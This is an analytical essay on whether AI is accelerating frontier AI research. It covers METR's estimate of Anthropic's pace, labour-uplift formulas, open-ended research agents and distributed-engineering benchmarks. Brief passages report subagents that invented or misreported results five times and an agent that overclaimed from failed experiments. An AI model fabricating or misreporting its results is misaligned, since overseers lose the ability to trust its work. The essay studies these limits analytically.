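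In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller, private version was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current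 ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure a developer's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not test unreleased models themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public case rests largely on one index.

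That index, AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's method assumes a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. It can therefore place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, and harder benchmarks can extend the scale as old ones saturate.

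METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the METR team, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

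The main figure amounts to nearly two years of earlier progress in one year. The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9.

This assumption matters so much because capability has no natural unit. Benchmark results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on how far apart the method places easy and hard tasks. Spreading the hard tasks further apart makes both the gains of recent models and the acceleration look larger. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the public index can't show whether there was a slight acceleration or a near tripling.

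METR offered two explanations for why the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure would be misleading.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and strengthened the case for a lasting change rather than a single jump. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster. This matters for the policy threshold, which refers to the fastest earlier rate that Anthropic sustained.

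METR then tentatively estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's figures at face value and puts the speed-up due to AI alone at about 1.7 times. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives the same result.

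The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong. The comment notes that OpenAI's pace of progress on the ordinary Epoch index also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so its acceleration may be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

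This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the pace has stayed high since. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its agents improve, and other developers with similar agents should speed up too. If the cause is a training method that arrived late, the pace should rise once and then hold steady. The public data are too sparse to distinguish between these causes, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for favouring AI assistance.

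All of METR's estimates concern well-specified tasks. The direct approach also uses benchmarks, though to judge the models that the developer builds rather than to judge agents as researchers. If Anthropic became much faster at improving performance on problems that a program can check, and only slightly faster at everything else, AECI could still show a doubling. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own earlier study, in which three measures accelerated. All three depended mainly on programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and train models on them.

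METR's newer tests give some reason for this concern. Its latest evaluations of public models included more open-ended work (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models' judgement is behind, but not whether it is improving more slowly.

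Despite these doubts, the assessment suggests that high scores on small tasks were compatible with both a large effect on the developer's pace and continued dependence on human researchers. Agents had nearly mastered the RE-Bench problems before METR credited AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration, the order the early-warning argument predicts. But METR also found that AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

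The result surprised forecasters who already knew the scores. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland and colleagues called METR's figure "very unexpected" and moved their forecasts for fully automated AI research forward to 2027.

### From overall acceleration to labour uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that for overall progress to double, the researchers themselves must speed up by much more than twofold.

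Progress in AI comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which let a developer get more out of the same compute. Cotra treats overall capability as the product of the two, so their growth rates add up. Suppose that better methods supplied a share *s* of earlier progress, and that training compute keeps growing as before. To double the overall rate, progress in methods has to speed up by

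speed-up in methods = 1 + 1/*s*

Methods must now be improving three times as fast if they supplied half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists often describe output that needs two inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which in this case is

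rate of progress in methods = *A* × *L*^α × *C*^(1−α)

where *L* is research labour, *C* is experiment compute, *A* is a constant and α is the weight of labour. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter about equally, so α is 0.5. Doubling both inputs then doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only √2, or about 1.4. If AI raises labour and leaves compute on its previous path, then

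labour uplift = (speed-up in methods)^(1/α)

With α at 0.5, this means squaring the speed-up, and Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more uplift to maintain the new pace. She suggests that after several months they may need about a tenfold uplift, which she compares to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less than this, because people who work in parallel get in each other's way.

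Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. Kwa (2026), in a personal analysis published by METR, uses a weight of 0.55 for labour, taken from Greenblatt, and finds that a doubling of overall research progress needs an uplift of about 3.5. He applies the formula to the doubling itself, without Cotra's first step or her allowance for harder ideas. The formula gives these values:

| Speed-up in methods | Labour weight 0.4 | Labour weight 0.5 | Labour weight 0.55 |
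|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 times | 9.9 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 times | 15.6 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

The form of the function is also an assumption. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, researchers who worked 100 times faster with no extra compute would make progress ten times as fast. This seems doubtful, because they would soon have far more ideas than they could test. If labour substitutes for compute less well than the function implies, doubling the rate of progress requires a larger uplift, and if it substitutes poorly enough, no uplift would be sufficient.

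Cotra's direction of inference is convincing, since experiments take compute as well as labour. Her figure of ten is much less well supported. She notes that it is consistent with Anthropic staff's estimate of their own speed-up, about 12 times, but that estimate came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Kwa concludes from the same arithmetic that, if overall progress responds so weakly to labour, Anthropic's threshold would not trigger until AI had automated more than about 90% of coding. A warning based on the developer's pace would therefore come only after AI was already doing much of the work.

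### How much credit belongs to experiment compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into the models themselves. This does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the two inputs would have risen together. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have *K* times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them *K* times the compute. With Greenblatt's weights,

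*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

Labour then accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and compute for 45%. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's effect on labour, 36% to compute, and the remaining 20% to everything else.

Staff accounts to METR make the mechanism plausible. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. The extra experiments need GPUs to run.

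The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could get more compute at a constant cost, because it has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli accepts that this assumption is probably false. But he calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

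Experiment compute was already growing in the reference period, so only growth beyond the earlier rate can explain an acceleration. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to publish figures for its experiment compute from before and after October 2025.

The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added compute because AI had made more experiments worthwhile, neither the extra labour nor the extra compute would have existed without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's division is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether limiting experiment compute would slow progress.

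His argument also lowers the labour uplift that Cotra's reasoning requires. If compute rises in step with labour, progress in methods speeds up by the same factor as labour, so a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times needs a labour uplift of only 2.5 to 3 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The required uplift is 6 to 9 times if compute stays on its old path. Researchers can test these figures by measuring labour uplift.

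### Measuring labour uplift

The easiest method is to ask the staff. Anthropic did so for several models, and in March 2026 the median respondent said that AI had increased their output fourfold. The next month, Anthropic said that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling its overall pace. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with the weights that Kwa uses, a true fourfold uplift would make overall research about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats the survey figure as too high and argues for questioning employees who understand exactly what the different measures of uplift mean.

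METR (2026) had already criticised such surveys in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

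Later in the spring, METR (2026) published its own survey of 349 technical workers. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work a person produced). The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The two can differ because people who can build things quickly also build things they wouldn't have bothered with before. For example, a researcher might make an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but it might hardly benefit the project. Value is more relevant to a developer's progress but harder to judge.

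Even the answers about value may be too high. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew this result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR was able to inspect public work by two of the respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and was confident that both had overstated it. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, use larger samples and also ask managers or productivity researchers.

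A randomised trial avoids self-reports, but the usual design, which compares work with and without AI, has become difficult to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers now refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results understate AI's effect. Measuring how long each task takes is also unreliable when a developer runs several agents at once.

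METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of a different design, in which nobody has to give up AI and each participant is randomly assigned a model. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants could not inflate the result by taking on easier or less valuable work.

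The 1.8 is the gain from one model to a later one, so the uplift over working without AI could be much larger. METR could repeat the comparison with each new generation and multiply the gains, as long as the task still left room for improvement. But the task, speeding up a fine-tuning script, is one of the seven in RE-Bench, and has a fixed goal, a reliable score and a budget of one working day. It would take longer and more expensive trials to measure how much faster the same people would be at choosing experiments for a frontier model, or at finding out why a large run had failed.

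## Whether frontier research breaks into benchmark-sized pieces

In METR's pilot, a newer model made people 1.8 times as fast at one fixed task. How much such a gain speeds up frontier development depends on how much of that work consists of similar tasks.

Benchmark scores carry over to frontier research only if, while a project is still under way, people can specify each piece before work on it starts, check it without waiting for the rest, and join the finished pieces with little extra work. Anyone can write up a finished project as a list of steps, so such a list is little evidence that the project met these conditions.

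A thousand separate one-hour maths problems meet all three conditions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. METR wants its long tasks to be hard to split this way. A typical one is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. If an agent can do a week of such work, a project needs to be split into fewer pieces, and there are fewer results to combine. But the tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, so a long time horizon does not show whether an agent can work out how to divide a project.

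### One project, piece by piece

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that can't be reduced to improving one metric. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They then asked each paper's authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model calls, GPU time and web access.

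One paper was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models can go wrong when new data differ systematically from the examples they were given, and the task was to design a detector for these shifts. The researchers supplied the question and estimated the computing power needed to answer it. The agent reviewed the literature and proposed methods that resembled the researchers' own early ideas. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found and fixed the fault.

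The agent then tried six approaches in small experiments, mostly with artificial shifts, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It still had about 110 hours before the original deadline, and used them to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called the leap from a few failed signals to this conclusion "highly non-scientific" and gave the paper 1 out of 6. The agent's other paper, on the personas that language models adopt, scored 2.

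| Piece of the TabPFN project | Can people specify it in advance? | Can they check it separately? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | No | No, its value depends on the answer | The researchers did it |
| Reviewing the literature | Mostly | Partly | The review impressed the researchers, though the paper cited 36 works and theirs cited 69 |
| Running the experiments | Yes | Yes | The agent did all the engineering, apart from one harness bug that people fixed |
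| Deciding what would settle the question | No | Only with expert judgement | The agent gave up on each approach after weak tests |
| Judging a surprising result | No | Partly | The agent traced an apparent reversal to a statistical error, but read too much into its failures |
| Writing the paper | Partly | Partly | The paper was hard to follow and broke the page limit |

The agent could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. It went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". It responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, and finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. The flaw came from a decision made on the first day, so improving the later pieces could not fix it. The AI reviewers saw only bad papers, so it is still unknown whether they can recognise good research.

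Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The agent had no option to report failure, which may have pushed it towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, the results were not simply what the team expected. Of 11 collaborators who made predictions about the engineering, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

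Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones may do better. In a rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex found a real dataset to work with but otherwise failed in much the same way. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. When METR (2026) tested the stronger Claude Mythos 5, it solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before. On an open-ended research task, however, it still made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

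More training on checkable pieces may not fix this. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) argues that if a reward measures task performance but not the quality of the method, optimising harder for it may reinforce shortcuts. Such a reward would favour results like DeepSeek's high-scoring but unstable connections.

The bigger uncertainty is how much of frontier development resembles the research in these papers. A conference paper has to be original, while a developer may gain more from many small improvements on known metrics. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier work depends on open-ended research.

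### How much the remaining work slows a project

Suppose a share *p* of a project's working time goes on pieces that AI speeds up *s* times, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. However fast AI does that work, the project can't go more than five times as fast, because the other 20% still takes a fifth of the original time.

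| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once AI is fast at most of the work, extending it to more of the work helps more than making it faster. A tenfold speed-up on 90% of a project saves more time than an unlimited speed-up on 80%. The 1.8-fold speed-up METR measured, applied to 80% of a project, would make the whole project about 1.55 times as fast.

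Splitting work into pieces and recombining them also takes time. If this adds a tenth of the original project time, the speed-up in the main example falls from 3.6 to 2.6. The extra time includes explaining each piece to an agent and working out what the agent did. Becker gave this as the reason a half-finished job can save a person no time.

The formula assumes that researchers need coding and other work in fixed proportions. Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output suggests that this assumption is too strict. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they had previously spent half their time coding, even instant coding would only have let them double their other work. With fixed proportions, they would then have needed only twice as much code.

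Kwa instead uses the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra applied to labour and compute, with coding and other research work as the two inputs. If AI speeds up only coding, then

labour uplift = (increase in code output)^*h*

where *h* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *h* at 0.5, eight times as much code gives an uplift of about 2.8. The rest of the job has not sped up, so each extra line of code adds less than the one before.

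Kwa also tried other assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work, and over a wide range the answer stayed within 3% of 2.8. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding, so coding must have become perhaps 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a roughly fourfold speed-up is enough. The totals are similar because the larger coding speed-up in the first case brings less benefit for its size.

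The result depends much more on how researchers used to spend their time. Kwa set *h* to 0.5 because that was about the median of the values people told him were reasonable. The uplift is 1.9 if *h* is 0.3 and 4.3 if it is 0.7.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed change when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1. His colleague Nate Rush thought that AI might make code 1.5 times as long and that much of it might have very little value, which would leave only about 2.5 times as much useful code and give an uplift of 1.6 under the formula. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. His claim that eight times the code means far less than eight times the research is well supported,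 but the evidence that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output is weaker.

### Checking and retrying

Amdahl's law assumes that AI does its pieces correctly. The 36% success rate for 20 steps at 95% reliability assumes that nobody catches an error. Now suppose that a check catches a share *c* of the errors, the agent gets one more try after each error caught, and the check never rejects correct work. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of getting a step right becomes

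*r* + (1 − *r*) × *c* × *r*

| Share of errors caught | Whole chain, one retry per step | Whole chain, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% |
| 80% | 79% | 81% |
| All | 95% | 100% |

Extra retries of a step barely help unless the check is nearly perfect, because most of the remaining errors are ones the check missed. A good check adds little work, since the agent has to repeat only about one step in 20. The alternative is to repeat the whole project. With five attempts and a reliable final check, at least one attempt succeeds 89% of the time, but the project may cost five times as much, which is too expensive for a large training run.

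These figures hold only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often not the case. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Retrying could help only on the remaining tasks, where the outcome varied between runs.

In the two research projects, the main agent delegated work to subagents, which invented or misreported results five times. The main agent was instructed to double-check their results and caught every case, but it had no comparable way to check its own decision to abandon an approach.

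A few such decisions can largely determine whether a project succeeds. Suppose a project has 18 checkable steps, each 99.75% reliable after a retry, and two judgements, each of which the agent gets right 70% of the time. The project succeeds about 47% of the time. Making the checkable steps perfect raises this only to 49%, while improving both judgements to 90% raises it to 77%.

### METR's November 2026 capability update

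The case for small tasks would be stronger if agents' judgement were improving along with their engineering. Kinniment and colleagues looked at both in METR's latest capability update. Besides the open-ended tasks, they added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that pace they would reach month-long tasks in about eight months.

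The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how uncertainty about human times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

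Work inside AI companies still looks harder than METR's tasks. According to Faisal, OpenAI said in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. If those ratios stayed constant, models' performance on real work would lag their performance on METR's tasks by about a year and a half, much longer than the 3.5 to 5.5 months that Greenblatt's figures imply. Naam's comparison is rough, but it suggests that even a task that an employee has split off from a larger project can be very unlike a benchmark task.

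METR's (2026) assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 also shows the gap between checkable work and the rest. METR considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly based on its good performance on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

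METR's own grades on the evaluation-design task were more favourable than Newsroom America's report that none of the designs was useful. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar, but also quotes METR as rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and every model a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The grades and the press reports could both be right if METR's bar is lower than its standard for using a design in its own research.

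METR's wording therefore describes clear progress within a year, which is missing from the statement that no design was useful. It is harder to say how fast judgement is improving compared with engineering, because METR has only a few tasks of this kind and two grades on a coarse scale cannot be converted into a doubling time.

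## Engineering for distributed training and serving

Frontier development means coordinating thousands of GPUs, and critics can object that agents have mostly worked on one or a few. Several benchmarks from 2026 directly test parts of that coordination, on up to 32 chips.

### How a model runs on many GPUs

Large models need many GPUs partly because they do not fit on one. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the parameter itself, its gradient (which way the current step should change it) and running averages that the training algorithm keeps. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or fourteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting intermediate results.

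Engineers divide the work in four main ways:

| Method | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and its own share of the examples | Gradients, so that all copies make the same update |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of the matrices in every layer | Partial results, within every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | The output of one block, which is the input to the next |
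| Expert parallelism | Some of the specialised sub-networks, or experts, of a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens, which travel to the GPU that holds their expert and back |

Tensor parallelism causes so much traffic that engineers usually keep it inside one node, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism causes less, but GPUs have to wait their turn. If *p* stages process a batch of examples in *m* equal parts, then

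idle share of time = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

In pipeline parallelism with four stages, the GPUs are idle 75% of the time if the batch is processed whole and about 16% if engineers split it into sixteen parts. Expert parallelism is only as fast as the GPU with the busiest experts. Data parallelism needs enough examples to occupy every copy of the model, so more copies require larger batches, and beyond a certain batch size the model learns less from each example. Large runs usually combine several of these methods.

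A faster component does not always make the whole system faster. Amdahl's law limits the gain, and overlapping work can limit it further. GPUs can communicate while they compute, so a step takes roughly as long as the slower of the two. Suppose computation takes 60 milliseconds and communication takes 50 at the same time. A kernel that halves the computation time cuts the step only from 60 milliseconds to 50, a 1.2-fold speedup. Memory can also limit speed when a model generates text. The GPUs have to read the active parameters from memory for every new token, so faster arithmetic helps little if the reading takes longer than the arithmetic.

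### Singularity-Bench

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on six tasks that range from pre-training a model to managing a cluster. Each agent paired one of seven models with Claude Code or Codex. For each task, the agent started from minimal code, had no internet access and built its own system in 4 to 12 hours. The researchers compared the agent's system with a human-built one on the same hardware, and they made the test environment harder to game for a higher score.

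The benchmark appeared in November 2026. The main results were these:

| Task | GPUs and time | Human-built reference | Reference score | Claude Opus 5.5 | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (perplexity, lower is better) | 4, 12 hours | OLMo 2 recipe | 14.17 | 12.77 | 12.89, Claude Opus 5 |
| Mid-training (accuracy) | 4, 12 hours | PRISM data mixture | 0.175 | 0.319 | 0.201, Claude Opus 5 |
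| Post-training (share of coding problems solved) | 4, 12 hours | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.530, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Inference (income per GPU-hour) | 4, 12 hours | SGLang | $8.18 | $11.52 | $9.70, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Agent harness (average task score) | 1, 6 hours | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.421, Kimi K3 |
| Cluster management (speed and coverage) | 16 on four nodes, 4 hours | Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.469, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

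Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. To combine the tasks, Zhou and colleagues divided each score by the reference score, or the other way round for perplexity, and took the average:

index = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄ + *r*₅ + *r*₆) ÷ 6

Each *r* is the ratio for one task, and a failed task counts as zero. The human-built systems therefore have an index of 1. Opus 5.5 scored 1.25 and GPT-6.1 Sol came second with 0.97. The ten agents other than Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60.

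Opus 5.5 matched or beat the reference on all six tasks, but some margins were small. It tied on post-training, where its model and the reference model each solved 18 problems that the other missed. Its lead on the harness task depends on one extra bug fix in six attempts. Without that fix, it would have scored about 0.40, below Claude Code.

The largest ratio, 1.82, comes from mid-training, a stage in which developers train a model on selected data before reinforcement learning. Every agent's model then went through the same five hours of reinforcement learning, which mostly taught it the expected answer format. Opus 5.5 had already trained its model to use that format and to finish within the length limit. This was good engineering, but it had little to do with coordinating GPUs. The mid-training ratio accounts for more than half of the index's excess over 1, and the other five ratios average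 1.14.

### Building a serving engine

The inference task is a better test of distributed engineering. The agent has to serve GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. It receives standard libraries and a slow example server, but none of the specialised serving engines that companies use.

The evaluation replays 16 recorded coding-agent sessions at once for 15 minutes. At every turn, a session resends its whole conversation, typically about 89,000 tokens, and requests a short reply. Completed requests earn $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. To prevent agents from trading quality for speed, at least 99% of finished replies must have the requested length, and the model must keep 95% of its normal accuracy on a set of maths problems that the agent does not know about in advance.

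Opus 5.5 used tensor parallelism to split each layer among the four GPUs. It also cached the results of processing each conversation, so that the engine had to process only the new text at the next turn. Caching was harder than usual because some of the model's layers keep a running summary of the text processed so far, and the engine needs a copy of that summary from exactly where the new text begins.

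New kernels for communication and for the model's hyper-connections (a widened residual path that DeepSeek also used) raised income during development from $7.23 to $8.08 per GPU-hour. Opus 5.5 later added a small layer to guess one token ahead, with the main model checking each guess, and income rose from $8.42 to $9.72 per GPU-hour. It also let requests with little new text go first so they no longer waited behind long ones.

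In the final test, the agent's engine completed 983 requests and SGLang completed 705, although both generated text at a median speed of about 125 tokens per second. The difference came from how long requests waited for their first token. One request in ten waited more than 12 seconds with SGLang, compared with more than about half a second with the agent's engine. An agent that optimized only median generation speed would have missed this gain.

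SGLang is a general-purpose engine and ran with its published settings for this model, while Opus 5.5 built an engine for one model, one machine and one kind of traffic. Human engineers with 12 hours to adapt SGLang to the same traffic might have closed much of the gap. The agents could not look up public code for such engines, but they may have learned from it during training. The result is good evidence that an agent can replace a standard engine when it knows the workload, but not that it is a better engineer than SGLang's developers.

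The results were also uneven. Zhou and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 on this task at five levels of reasoning effort, and two of the five resulting engines earned less than SGLang. In the main comparison, six of the 11 agents scored zero. An engine built by one of these six kept processing requests after the senders had disconnected. The accuracy test's 560 requests queued behind this abandoned work and all timed out, although the engine gave valid answers when tested by itself.

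Dividing the work among agents could help or hurt. When the researchers required at least five subagent tasks, Opus 5.5's income at one effort level rose from $7.31 to $10.32, but GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Sol gave 18 subagents separate kernels and settings to improve, and kept the GPUs for itself. The project became a series of patches to the slow example server, which Sol had replaced within the first hour when it worked alone. Opus 5.5 gave most of its subagents a GPU to test their work. These are single runs, but Sol's project clearly suffered because Sol split it into small pieces before settling the overall design.

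### From four GPUs to thousands

In the pre-training task, Opus 5.5 beat the OLMo 2 recipe with half the computation. It chose a smaller model, a different algorithm for updating the parameters and smaller batches, and it gradually reduced the size of the updates to zero over the last 40% of training.

OLMo's developers designed their recipe for much longer runs. Zhou and colleagues tried two published OLMo models and kept the one that did better in 12 hours, but otherwise followed the recipe. The agent could fit every setting to the 12-hour budget, so its advantage comes partly from specialisation, as it did for the serving engine.

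A frontier developer would have to test which of these choices still help in a larger run. The smaller batch probably would not help. Opus 5.5 used about a million tokens per batch, or 250,000 for each GPU. The same batch spread over 10,000 GPUs would give each one only 100 tokens per step, far too few to keep it busy. The agent's model had only 1.1 billion parameters, which fit on one GPU, so data parallelism was enough. None of the agents tried a mixture of experts, so none had to make expert parallelism work.

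Other difficulties are almost invisible on four GPUs. When GPUs exchange results at every step, they all wait for the slowest. Suppose, for illustration, that each GPU has a 0.1% chance of being slow in any given step, independently of the others:

| Number of GPUs | Steps with no slow GPU |
|---|---|
| 4 | 99.6% |
| 32 | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

An agent could ignore this problem on four GPUs and lose almost nothing, but on 10,000 GPUs it would affect nearly every step, even if no hardware failed.

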